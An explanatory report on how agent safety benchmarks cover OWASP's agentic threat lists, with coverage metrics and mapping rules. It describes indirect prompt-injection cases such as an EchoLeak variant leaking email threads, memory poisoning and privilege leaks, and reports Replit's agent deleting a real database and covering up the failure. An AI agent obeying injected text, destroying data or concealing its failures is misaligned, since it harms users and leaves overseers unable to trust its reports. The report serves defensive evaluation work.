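# How well agent safety benchmarks cover OWASP's agentic threat categories

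## OWASP's threat lists and the benchmarks compared with them

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools, often with a memory and delegated permissions. It can send email, run code, move money or change a database, so its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer. Security specialists have therefore listed the threats that agents face, and researchers have built benchmarks, fixed collections of test cases for measuring how often an agent behaves unsafely.

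OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes two lists of threats to agents. The first, from February 2025, has fifteen threats numbered T1 to T15. The second, from December 2025, is a Top 10 numbered ASI01 to ASI10. A company can use either list to decide what to defend against, and may then use a benchmark to test its defences. The results are only useful for this if the benchmark's test cases exercise the threats on the list. Benchmark builders choose and name risks themselves, so this coverage has to be checked.

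### Tools, memory and injected instructions

An agent's model only produces text. Software turns some of that text into calls to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and feeds the results back so the model can choose its next step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes the strongest agents as systems that reliably carry out long sequences of actions on their own, keep memory across sessions and work with other agents.

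An agent's memory can be short-term, lasting for one session, or long-term, kept in storage that the agent can consult weeks later. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the current version of the document that contains the T list, counts both as targets. Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a document store and paste what they find into the model's input.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The agent runs a client, which connects to each tool through a server. A separate standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers messages between agents. These standards let a developer plug in a tool that a stranger wrote, and the agent reads that tool's description and output along with its other input.

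Everything the agent reads reaches the model as text, and the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions. An attacker can type instructions to the model (direct prompt injection) or hide them in data that the agent will read later, such as an email or a tool's output (indirect prompt injection). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by the co-lead of OWASP's agent work, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends a company an email with a hidden request to reply with the whole conversation and its earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the agent reads the hidden request, treats it as part of the task and sends the material out, without the employee clicking on anything.

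### How OWASP made the lists

OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes free tools, documentation and standards for software security, and is best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how a similar Top 10 for applications built on language models began as an urgent response to failures in 2023 and 2024, then grew into the GenAI Security Project. The project had more than 30,000 members by September 2026, when OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of the language model list and an Agent Control Standard.

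Within that project, the Agentic Security Initiative wrote both lists of threats to agents. Version 1.0 of its threats document appeared in February 2025. The document organises threats around the parts of an agent, using six yes-or-no questions about whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its job, or works with other agents. Each yes leads to a group of threats. The document draws on earlier taxonomies from the US standards agency NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and vendors. It leaves out general threats that other OWASP guides already cover, so a threat missing from the T list is sometimes covered in another list.

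OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 as a shorter guide to the most critical risks. Its press release (OWASP, 2025) credits more than 100 contributors and over a year of work, with a review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP also circulated drafts, and Sotiropoulos names Microsoft, JPMorgan and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those consulted. Some draft names still appear in print, such as "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release for what the final list calls Agent Goal Hijack, and "Memory & Context Injection", which is sometimes used for ASI06.

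Reported incidents also shaped the list. In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name a case for each of six. For example, they cite EchoLeak for ASI01 and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06. They name no incident for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. The evidence for the categories, at least as OWASP presented it, was therefore uneven at launch and thinnest for messages between agents, spreading failures and misplaced human trust.

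Later cases fit the categories well enough. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, assigns at least one ASI code to each of the 451 records that fall within OWASP's scope. This is a weak test because OWASP also defined the scope.

OWASP released version 1.1 of the threats document alongside the Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call it a minor update to keep the two documents consistent. It added two threats, T16 (abuse of protocols such as MCP and A2A) and T17 (compromise of the agent's supply chain). Adding T17 reversed an earlier decision that supply chains needed no new threat because the language model Top 10 covers them. The passage explaining that decision, apparently left over from version 1.0, still appears in version 1.1, a few pages before the table that includes T17.

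Both versions remain in use. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) measured a test suite against the fifteen threats in version 1.0 in September 2026, nine months after version 1.1 came out. A claim to cover "OWASP's agentic threats" is therefore ambiguous without a version number.

### The two lists side by side

The table describes each category in plain words. Its last column pairs categories based on a reading of the two sets of definitions. OWASP's official mapping is in Appendix A of the Top 10 document and takes precedence wherever the pairings differ. "In part" marks categories that overlap but don't fully match.

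| Code | OWASP's name | Plain meaning | Closest on the other list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers plant instructions that redirect what the agent is trying to do | T6 |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | T2 |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acquires or passes on more authority than it should have | T3, T9; T14 in part |
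| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or tampered tool, model, prompt or outside agent | T17; T16 in part |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | T11 |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or context steers later behaviour | T1 |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | T12, T16 |
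| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and does more harm as it goes | T5 in part |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | T15; T10 in part |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts harmfully on its own | T13; T7 in part |
| T1 | Memory Poisoning | Attackers put false data into the agent's memory | ASI06 |
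| T2 | Tool Misuse | Attackers trick the agent into abusing tools it has permission to use | ASI02 |
| T3 | Privilege Compromise | Attackers exploit badly managed permissions | ASI03 |
| T4 | Resource Overload | Attackers exhaust the agent's computing power, memory or paid services | None |
| T5 | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | A model's false output feeds on itself and spreads | ASI08 in part |
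| T6 | Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | Attackers alter the agent's plans or goals | ASI01 |
| T7 | Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | The agent reaches its goal by harmful or deceptive means | ASI10 in part |
| T8 | Repudiation and Untraceability | Poor records leave nobody able to trace what the agent did | None |
| T9 | Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | Attackers pose as a user or as an agent | ASI03 |
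| T10 | Overwhelming Human in the Loop | Attackers wear out human reviewers with requests | ASI09 in part |
| T11 | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | Attackers get malicious code to run through the agent (RCE is remote code execution) | ASI05 |
| T12 | Agent Communication Poisoning | Attackers feed false information into the channels between agents | ASI07 |
| T13 | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent works unnoticed among others | ASI10 |
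| T14 | Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | People exploit the trust and delegation between agents | ASI03 in part |
| T15 | Human Manipulation | Attackers use the agent to mislead someone who trusts it | ASI09 |
| T16 | Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (new in 1.1) | Attackers exploit flaws in MCP or A2A | ASI07; ASI04 in part |
| T17 | Supply Chain Compromise (new in 1.1) | A harmful component gets into the agent from outside | ASI04 |

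T5 and ASI08 both have "cascading" in their names, but they cover different problems. T5 concerns hallucinations. A model produces something false, and the agent reinforces it by storing it, reflecting on it or passing it on, which can happen inside a single agent. ASI08 concerns any fault, malicious or accidental, that spreads across linked agents. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, the agents downstream believe the alert, and their automatic responses shut down the organisation's own systems. Both codes apply if the original alert was a hallucination, but only ASI08 applies if a failed sensor raised it. A test in which one agent gradually convinces itself of a false medical guideline fits T5 but does not test ASI08.

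T4 and T8 have no category of their own in the Top 10. A benchmark that checks whether an attacker can run up an agent's computing bill therefore counts towards coverage of the T list but, on a strict reading, not of the Top 10. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a set of safety filters for agents, and its taxonomy of agent risks covers 8 of the 17 T threats (47 per cent) and 6 of the 10 ASI categories (60 per cent). The count falls from eight to six because T3 and T9 merge into ASI03 and T4 drops out. The percentage is higher only because of how OWASP divided up the Top 10.

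T7 and ASI10 are the loosest match in the table. OWASP's summary of T7 describes agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", but the longer entry in the same document begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. Sotiropoulos puts both compromised agents and agents that drift from their purpose under ASI10. A test of an agent that lies to finish its task, with no attacker involved, fits only part of each description.

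OWASP's own writers classify the same incidents differently. In 2025 an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into the code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it to developers. The launch post for the Top 10 uses the case as an example of tool misuse (ASI02), while version 1.1 of the threats document, released at the same time, uses it as an example of supply chain attacks. Both labels are defensible, since a tampered update led to a dangerous use of tools. The launch post also uses Replit's coding agent, which deleted a real database and then covered up the failure, as an example of rogue agents. The threats document again lists this case under supply chain attacks, which is harder to defend because neither account mentions a tampered component. If OWASP's writers differ this much, outsiders who classify test cases will disagree too, unless they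 state their rules.

### How a test case works

A benchmark's test case has four parts. The task is what the agent has to do. The environment is the set of tools, files and accounts the agent can use, usually simulated so that nobody is harmed. The pressure is whatever might lead the agent to behave unsafely. The scorer is the rule used after the run to judge whether the agent behaved safely.

OWASP's scenarios convert easily into this form. In one, a user asks an office assistant for an email summary, unaware that messages in the inbox contain instructions to leak data. To turn this into a test case, a researcher would build a mock inbox with a tool for sending mail, plant the instructions in one message, and give the agent the user's request. The scorer would check whether the agent sent a message to the attacker's address.

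How a benchmark scores an agent matters as much as the attack it uses. An agent can leak a file and still return a good summary, so a scorer that checks only the final reply, which is mostly what users see, would pass it. Checking only for leaks is not enough either, because an agent that refuses to open the user's inbox would get full marks. Careful benchmarks therefore also record whether the agent finished the user's task.

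*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* suggests starting with OWASP's list and creating tests for each item. A tester writes some starting prompts, varies them by paraphrase or translation, and decides in advance what counts as a violation. Comparing an existing benchmark with the list reverses this process, because someone has to infer from a test's four parts which threat it exercises.

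### Where the danger comes from

Benchmarks differ most in the source of the pressure on the agent to act unsafely. The five main sources are a harmful user, poisoned data, the task's incentives, the agent's own tendencies, and other agents. This grouping is not OWASP's, but it helps explain why some benchmarks fit OWASP's lists easily and others barely fit. The mock inbox can be used for all five sources.

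Benchmarks of harmful requests measure how often an agent refuses tasks such as writing and sending phishing emails. An agent that complies is working as its user intends, and the victims are strangers. Most of OWASP's categories describe someone subverting an agent against its owner or user, so a plain harmful request doesn't clearly fit any of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* counts an adversary's use of an agent under ASI10, but other mappers could classify it differently.

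In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest but the malicious instruction arrives in outside content, such as an email. This type of attack fits OWASP's categories best, and it may count under ASI01, ASI02 or ASI06, depending on what the injected text does. The timing of the attack can also vary. Scale AI's *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* reports on ASPI, a test of agents that stop to ask a clarifying question. The answer they need and the instruction they should ignore often arrive in the same message, so a filter cannot always remove the instruction and keep the answer. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a filter on suspicious content reduced attack success from 35.7 to 27.0 per cent.

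An agent's task can also create danger without an attacker. For example, an agent told to empty an inbox by five o'clock might delete messages it should have answered. OWASP includes scenarios of this kind under T7, such as a trading agent that breaks regulations to meet a profit target.

If the agent deletes messages without a deadline or any other incentive to do so, the cause lies in its own tendencies. It may have misread the request, invented a task or assumed a permission that nobody gave it. Sotiropoulos describes the Replit case this way, saying that the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and carried it out. A researcher can separate the effect of an incentive from that of a tendency by rerunning the test without the incentive and checking whether the behaviour persists. Incentive-driven and tendency-driven failures are both no-adversary failures, meaning that the agent causes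 harm although nobody attacked it or asked for harm. In the summary table of the threats document, only T7 and T8 describe harm that needs no attacker.

Finally, the email might come from another agent in the same system that is controlled by an attacker or passes on a mistake. This group includes ASI07, ASI08, T12, T13 and T14. Testing these threats requires at least two agents, or a convincing simulation of the second, which a benchmark built around one assistant and one inbox lacks. Sotiropoulos's slides make a similar division by type of product. They single out ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09 for an embedded assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and ASI03, ASI04, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10 for a distributed network of agents.

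OWASP's lists also have limits. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds gaps in OWASP's agent guidance on hardware attacks and on agents that keep learning while in use. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits OWASP with turning scattered research into categories that people can test, but considers the Top 10 format narrow and weak on content safety, the focus of many tests with a harmful user. A comparison therefore has to cover both the OWASP threats that benchmarks leave untested and the harms that benchmarks test but OWASP's lists omit.

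## What it means for a benchmark to cover a threat category

Coverage is the extent to which a benchmark's test cases exercise the categories in a given threat list. A test case exercises a category if it includes the mechanism the category describes, gives the agent the permissions and stored data that the mechanism needs, and uses a scorer that would detect the failure. A case that doesn't meet all three conditions still produces a score, often a misleadingly good one, because an agent that never encounters an attack, or has no means of carrying it out, looks safe.

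The definition adapts two requirements from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes a checklist for benchmark builders. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the evaluation result is positive if and only if the agent succeeded. For threats, task validity depends on the mechanism and the permissions, and outcome validity depends on the scorer.

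### When a test case counts

Benchmarks of harmful requests, such as AgentHarm (110 tasks), do not test Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), because no attacker diverts the agent from what its user wanted. This is true even if the agent sends the same phishing email that a hijacked agent would have sent.

A test's files can also contain a mechanism that never comes into play when the test is run. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King and colleagues describe ACE, a corpus of 4,047 recorded agent sessions for testing attack detectors. They planted something malicious, such as a tampered tool or a poisoned file, in 2,822 of the sessions. In 1,002 of these, more than a third, the agent never used what they had planted. They call these sessions dormant and do not count them as attacks. When they rescored their detectors on a broader definition that included the dormant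 sessions, accuracy fell by 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because those sessions contained little to detect.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, is designed to avoid dormant cases. Each case starts after the agent has called the user's tool and received a reply containing the attacker's instruction, so the attack always reaches the model. This makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic, because the agent never decides whether to fetch the content and no real tool runs.

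The same team also found attacks that no agent could have carried out. GPT-4 had drafted the attackers' instructions, and about 30 per cent of the drafts left out details that the tool required. One instruction was to sell 50 units of the user's Bitcoin, but it didn't specify the currency to sell for. An agent that obeyed would have had to ask for the currency, and the scorer would have recorded a failed attack. Zhan and colleagues added "for USD" to the instruction and repaired the other drafts by hand. Without these repairs, the benchmark would have made agents look more resistant than they were.

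Missing state in a test environment is harder to spot than a missing parameter. AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, hides its attacks in data that tools return during a single task. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that this leaves persistence across sessions untested, and draws a comparison with two forms of cross-site scripting, an attack on websites. Reflected code affects only the visit in which the site returns it, while stored code sits in the site's database and can affect anyone who loads the page later. Memory Poisoning (T1) resembles the stored form. Injecting an instruction to "remember this for next time" tests for it only if the agent's memory survives the first session and the agent loads that memory in a second one.

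Scorers can miss violations even when they have plenty of information. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a single call to a language model judge with a grading system that also applied fixed rules to the agent's tool calls. The judge had the full transcript, including every tool call, and the grader's source code, but it still missed 12 of 27 safety violations and sometimes excused the agent's behavior. When the judge was also given the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Twenty-seven violations is a small sample, but the comparison covered more than 2,000 runs by five models, and it suggests that scorers should use fixed rules wherever possible.

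Checking only the end result is weaker still. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) re-examined runs from τ², a benchmark that scores customer service agents on the final state of a database and the agent's final message. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Many violations were minor. For example, the agent often wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade but which need not harm anyone. Skipping steps such as asking for confirmation is more worrying for coverage. An agent that skips the confirmation but guesses right still leaves the database in the correct state, so a test scored this way does not exercise any category that depends on the agent acting without approval.

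Some attacks leave no trace in the evidence a benchmark scores. In one ACE attack, a tampered tool reads a password file and writes the contents to a log, and neither step appears in the agent's transcript. Detectors that saw only the transcript, the user's prompt and the tool descriptions scored 0.586 on average, close to guessing, while detectors that saw the operating system's record of what the programs did scored 0.976. A benchmark that runs this attack but scores the transcript includes the mechanism and the permissions but measures almost nothing. King and colleagues don't count 14 of their 141 malicious designs as attacks for their detectors to find, because those designs, which include messages hidden in white space, leave no sign in either of their two sources of evidence.

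If the agent reads the attack, could carry it out and refuses, the case has still tested the category, and the agent has passed. Three of ACE's 17 combinations of attack and delivery route never produced a successful attack because the agent always refused. These combinations are useless for training a detector, which requires examples of successful attacks, but they would be good test cases in a benchmark of agents. Whether a case counts as coverage therefore depends partly on what the benchmark is for.

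### Presence, breadth and depth

Once someone has decided which cases count, the results go into a coverage matrix, a table with benchmarks or test cases as rows and threat categories as columns. The simplest thing to read from it is presence. A category is present if at least one test case exercises it. Breadth is the share of the list that is present:

breadth = categories with at least one test case ÷ categories on the list

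Breadth treats a category with one test case and a category with a thousand as equals. A second measure, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places, takes the proportions into account:

effective number of categories = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of test cases in a category, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum covers every category present. The result is the effective number of categories, meaning the number of equally common categories that would give the same spread. It is 4 if four categories each hold a quarter of the cases, and it falls towards 1 if one of the four holds nearly all of them. When a case fits several categories, whoever counts the cases can either count it once in each or divide it between them, and has to state which.

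Depth is the variety of test cases within one category. The number of cases is a poor measure of it, because a few parts can be combined automatically into many cases. InjecAgent (Zhan et al.) has 17 user requests, each with its own tool, and 62 attacker instructions. It pairs every request with every instruction, which makes 17 × 62 = 1,054 test cases from only 79 parts. In all of them, the attack arrives as an instruction inside a tool's reply. The attackers' goals vary more. The 62 instructions fall into six kinds, from unlocking a front door to stealing medical records, with between 6 and 15 instructions in each. Applying the effective-number formula to those six groups gives about 5.8. InjecAgent is therefore deep in the harms an injected instruction can cause but shallow in the ways an instruction can get in, so a claim about depth has to name the feature that varies.

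None of these numbers measures whether a benchmark emphasizes the right threats. An evenly spread benchmark has as many test cases for a trivial threat as for a serious one, and a builder who cares mostly about stolen passwords may have good reason to write an uneven one. The effective number is most useful for spotting benchmarks that list many categories but concentrate their test cases in a few.

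### InjecAgent measured against real incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) is a worked example, built to let people compare the failures agents have had in public with those that benchmarks simulate. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and researchers' blogs, and found 602 candidate events. Merging duplicates left 487 records, covering disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and labels for what happened and how. A real party suffered harm in 184 of them, and most of the others are vulnerabilities or demonstrations.

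The registry is a sample of the incidents people chose to publish, and Kumar and colleagues state that it should not be used to estimate failure rates. They searched in English, and one independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis. One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person could see those labels while reviewing them, so we don't know how often two people working independently would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. These limits matter a good deal for counting incidents but less for a coverage audit, which can use the registry's vocabulary without relying on its counts.

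Part of that vocabulary is a list of twelve "surfaces", the kinds of system or component involved in an event:

- enterprise assistants, coding agents, browser agents and agents that operate a computer
- MCP servers, agent frameworks, plug-ins and memory stores
- systems of several agents, consumer chatbots, autonomous operations and "other"

Kumar and colleagues placed InjecAgent's 1,054 cases on this list according to the product that each user tool most resembles. The cases fall under three surfaces, with 434 under enterprise assistants, 434 under browser agents and 186 under coding agents. Each count is a multiple of 62 because the mapping sorts the 17 user tools, rather than the individual cases, into groups of seven, seven and three, and each tool is paired with the same 62 attacker instructions.

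InjecAgent's breadth is therefore 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. The three surfaces' shares of the cases are 0.412, 0.412 and 0.176, so −Σ p ln p is about 1.04 and the effective number is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. The maximum for three surfaces is 3, so the cases are spread almost evenly. If InjecAgent had put 1,000 cases on one surface and 27 on each of the other two, breadth would still be 25 per cent, but the effective number would be about 1.3.

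How many surfaces InjecAgent covers depends heavily on how literally one reads the benchmark. It runs a general test program rather than a browser agent or an enterprise assistant. That program would count as an agent framework under AIR's own rules, and on that reading all 1,054 cases fall on one surface out of twelve. Kumar and colleagues report this and leave it out of their count of three. The total of twelve is also debatable, because it mixes whole products with components and includes "other", which nobody could set out to cover.

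These are AIR's surfaces, which describe where an event happened, whereas most OWASP categories describe what went wrong. An injected instruction can hijack an agent's goal on any of the twelve surfaces, so a benchmark could cover all of them and still test only ASI01. A count of surfaces also doesn't show that every InjecAgent case has an attacker, while the registry includes failures without one.

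### Coverage tables by benchmark builders

Several teams have published coverage tables for their own work. King and colleagues are unusually frank in theirs, which compares the ACE study against 25 categories, the ten in OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications and the fifteen in version 1.0 of the threats document. They mark 11 as represented, three as partly covered and 11 as out of scope. They add that "represented" means the study includes at least one attack of that kind, not every variant that OWASP describes.

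The two lists give different pictures. ACE represents 6 of the 10 language model categories but only 5 of the 15 agentic threats:

| ACE's coverage | Threats in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Represented | T1, T2, T4, T8, T11 |
| Partly covered | T3, T6, T7 |
| Out of scope | T5, T9, T10, T12, T13, T14, T15 |

The gaps have mostly practical causes. ACE has only one agent, so it cannot test threats between agents (T12 to T14). It has no login system, so it cannot test identity spoofing (T9). Two threats (T10 and T15) target a human, and the corpus does not include one. Privilege Compromise (T3) gets a partial mark because ACE includes stolen credentials but no system of user roles for an attacker to abuse.

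The study's abstract gives the total as 14 of 25, or 56 per cent, counting both full and partial marks. Counting only full marks gives 44 per cent. For the agentic threats alone, the figures are 53 per cent with partial marks and 33 per cent without. All four percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one could form a quite different impression of the corpus depending on which one it is.

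Combining two lists also counts some attacks twice. ACE gets two marks for attacks that exhaust a machine's resources, one for Unbounded Consumption on the language model list and one for Resource Overload (T4) on the agentic list. One kind of attack, tricking the agent into running a shell command, counts toward four categories. The marks also don't show how widely the number of successful sessions varies between categories. The kinds of attack that King and colleagues link by name to Tool Misuse (T2) account for 914 successful sessions, while the mark for Repudiation and Untraceability (T8) is based on one kind, tampering with audit logs, which accounts for 11.

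Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, took a different approach. ADR is a system that Uber uses to detect attacks on its employees' agents, and the team built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, to evaluate it. They drew up their own list of 17 attack techniques from public frameworks, including OWASP's, from published incidents, from Uber's monitoring data and from conversations with security testers. They then scored nine benchmarks against it. AgentDojo got 4 of 17 and AgentHarm 6 of 17. No earlier benchmark got more than 6, and ADR-Bench got 17 of 17. (The number has nothing to do with the 17 threats in version 1.1 of OWASP's document.)

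A perfect score is unsurprising when the same people write the list and the tests. The ACE study also has a table of this kind. King and colleagues sorted their attacks into 12 mechanics, or types of action that a monitoring system could observe, and compared other benchmarks on them. ACE covers all 12 mechanics but scores 44 per cent on OWASP's list.

| Benchmark | List | Who wrote the list | Score |
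|---|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench | 17 techniques | ADR-Bench's builders | 17 of 17 |
| AgentHarm | 17 techniques | ADR-Bench's builders | 6 of 17 |
| AgentDojo | 17 techniques | ADR-Bench's builders | 4 of 17 |
| ACE | 12 mechanics | ACE's builders | 12 of 12 |
| ACE | 25 threat categories | OWASP | 11 of 25, and 3 in part |
| InjecAgent | 12 surfaces | AIR's authors | 3 of 12 |

The choice of list can reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues credit AgentHarm with six of Uber's 17 techniques and AgentDojo with four. On ACE's list of 12 mechanics, AgentHarm gets a mark for only one, while AgentDojo gets at least a partial mark for four or more. AgentDojo's injected instructions closely resemble several of ACE's mechanics, and AgentHarm's harmful requests do not. AgentHarm's higher score on Uber's list is harder to explain, because Li and colleagues publish only the totals, not the techniques they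 credited to each benchmark. They also say that AgentSafetyBench has broader coverage than AgentDojo, although their table gives both 4 of 17. Publishing the marks for each technique would have settled such questions.

A benchmark's coverage score also depends on how finely the list divides its subject. Uber's list has separate entries for insecure supply chains, tools that change after the user has approved them, malicious tools that imitate trusted ones, and connections to unvetted MCP servers. On a plain reading of the definitions, all four belong largely to one OWASP category, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04). A benchmark from before MCP was common loses several points on Uber's list for what would be a single gap on the Top 10. On the same reading, Uber's list has no technique that matches Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) or Cascading Failures (ASI08), so a score of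 17 of 17 on it does not mean full coverage of the Top 10.

Uber's engineers wanted to protect employees who connect agents to outside tools, and their list reflects that. But a team that introduces a benchmark has to show that existing ones leave something out, and it also chooses the list, the level of detail and the rules for giving credit. Its coverage comparisons therefore call for caution, even when made in good faith. The same applies to AIR, which presents its registry as a way to find gaps in evaluations and also uses it to generate its own tests. AIR's InjecAgent mapping is easier to trust than a bare total because the paper gives the number of cases on each surface and includes the mapping in its supplementary material.

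A benchmark can also cover many categories with only a few tests of each. ADR-Bench has 302 tasks, but 260 are harmless ones that test for false alarms. The other 42 are attacks covering all 17 techniques, an average of about two and a half each. Sorted into the list's five broader groups, they number 19, 5, 5, 9 and 4. That is a reasonable spread, with an effective number of about 4.1 out of 5, but most groups contain very few attacks. Uber's detector caught one of the five attacks in the group for abuse of permissions, and one more catch would have doubled its score there from 20 to 40 per cent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends running a fixed number of trials for each route of attack, such as 100, and reporting results with confidence intervals. Repeated trials would make the result for a given test more reliable, but they would not make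 the tests more varied.

Coverage is most safely measured against a list that someone else wrote for another purpose. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats coverage as a matter of content validity, which means whether a test samples everything it claims to measure. It cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto a list of model capabilities based on the EU's AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6 per cent of the relevant coverage and reliability for 31.2 per cent. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A table using only the benchmarks' own headings would have left out those three capabilities, so it would not have shown the gap.

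OWASP's lists serve the same purpose for agents, but they are incomplete too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the language model Top 10 has no separate category for an agent's memory or for communication between agents. They have to file attacks on memory under prompt injection and data poisoning, and they describe their whole mapping to the list as conceptual and not one-to-one. A benchmark could therefore cover all ten categories without ever giving an agent a memory. The agentic Top 10 fills both gaps, but *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored it against a much longer inventory of risks and found that it addressed 65.3 per cent of the items and earned the top mark on only 14.5 per cent. The agentic Top 10 still ranked first among the frameworks compared. Even a benchmark that fully covered ASI01 to ASI10 could leave about a third of that inventory untested.

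## How to decide which category a test case belongs to

To fill in a coverage matrix, someone has to match each test case to one or more categories. Two people working only from the category names could easily fill in different matrices for the same benchmark, because one test can involve several categories. For example, an injected email can change an agent's goal, make it misuse a tool and have it log in with somebody else's password, so a test built around that email involves ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03.

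### OWASP's boundary rules

OWASP drew some of the boundaries itself, in the Top 10 document. Four categories involve an agent's tools, and they differ in what the agent had permission to do and where the danger came from:

- If the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but stays within its existing privileges, the case is Tool Misuse (ASI02).
- If the agent gains or inherits further privileges, it is Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03).
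- If the agent ends up running injected code, it is Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05).
- If the tool was malicious at its source, before the agent ever used it, it is a supply chain vulnerability (ASI04).

Sotiropoulos's talk gives an example of each. For ASI02, a tool accepts commands such as "clean old items", and an attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent already has permission to delete records, so its privileges don't change. For ASI03, a developer's assistant holds a powerful GitHub access token. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff, and an attacker gets that agent to make a private repository public.

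The example for ASI04 is less clear. An attacker crafts metadata or parameters that cause a GitHub tool to return text suggesting further actions, and the agent carries them out. If the metadata belongs to the tool, someone has tampered with the tool and ASI04 fits. If it belongs to a repository that an untampered tool reads, ASI01 fits instead under OWASP's rule.

Three other categories differ in how long the attacker's influence lasts and whether an attacker is in control at all. ASI01 covers direct redirection of the agent, ASI06 covers lasting corruption of its stored context, and ASI10 covers an agent that drifts into harmful behaviour with no attacker in control. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes that category's core issue as untrusted input that an agent "carries forward" instead of merely processing.

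Sotiropoulos's slide on ASI06 also counts misleading content in the short-term context window, which holds everything the model is reading at the moment. Taken literally, this would put every indirect prompt injection under ASI06, because injected text, such as an email, has to enter the context window to work. Limiting ASI06 to lasting corruption avoids this problem and is the better rule for mapping test cases.

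ASI08 applies only when a fault spreads beyond its origin. A test case in which poisoned memory misleads one agent belongs under ASI06, and it also belongs under ASI08 only if the error spreads and causes damage elsewhere. The slides are a poor guide to this distinction because their explanation of how ASI08 works repeats the one for ASI06 almost word for word, apparently by mistake.

### Why one failure fits several categories

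Even with these rules, many cases fit more than one category, because a category may describe a failure's trigger, its mechanism, or its outcome (the resulting damage). Sorting road accidents into "ice", "skidding" and "broken leg" would cause the same problem, since one accident could belong in all three groups.

In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, a poisoned entry in an assistant's memory causes it to tell a finance worker that a fraudulent supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the worker approves it. The mechanism is ASI06, and the last step, a person trusting the agent too much, is ASI09. The example for ASI05 begins exactly like a goal hijack, with an agent called Auto-GPT reading a web page that tells it to download and run a script.

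*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) handles the overlap by requiring a minimum level of evidence for each code and allowing a record to have several codes. The table paraphrases its rules. The last column is this report's interpretation, and neither AIR nor OWASP labels the codes this way.

| Code | Evidence that AIR requires | What the code mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's aims, decisions or actions | Mechanism |
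| ASI02 | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges | Mechanism |
| ASI03 | Someone or something abuses credentials, identity, delegation or inherited privileges | Mechanism |
| ASI04 | A tool, package, model, dataset, registry or update is hostile or compromised | Trigger |
| ASI05 | Code or a command runs somewhere it should not have been able to run | Mechanism |
| ASI06 | Corrupted stored or retrievable context affects what the agent does later | Mechanism |
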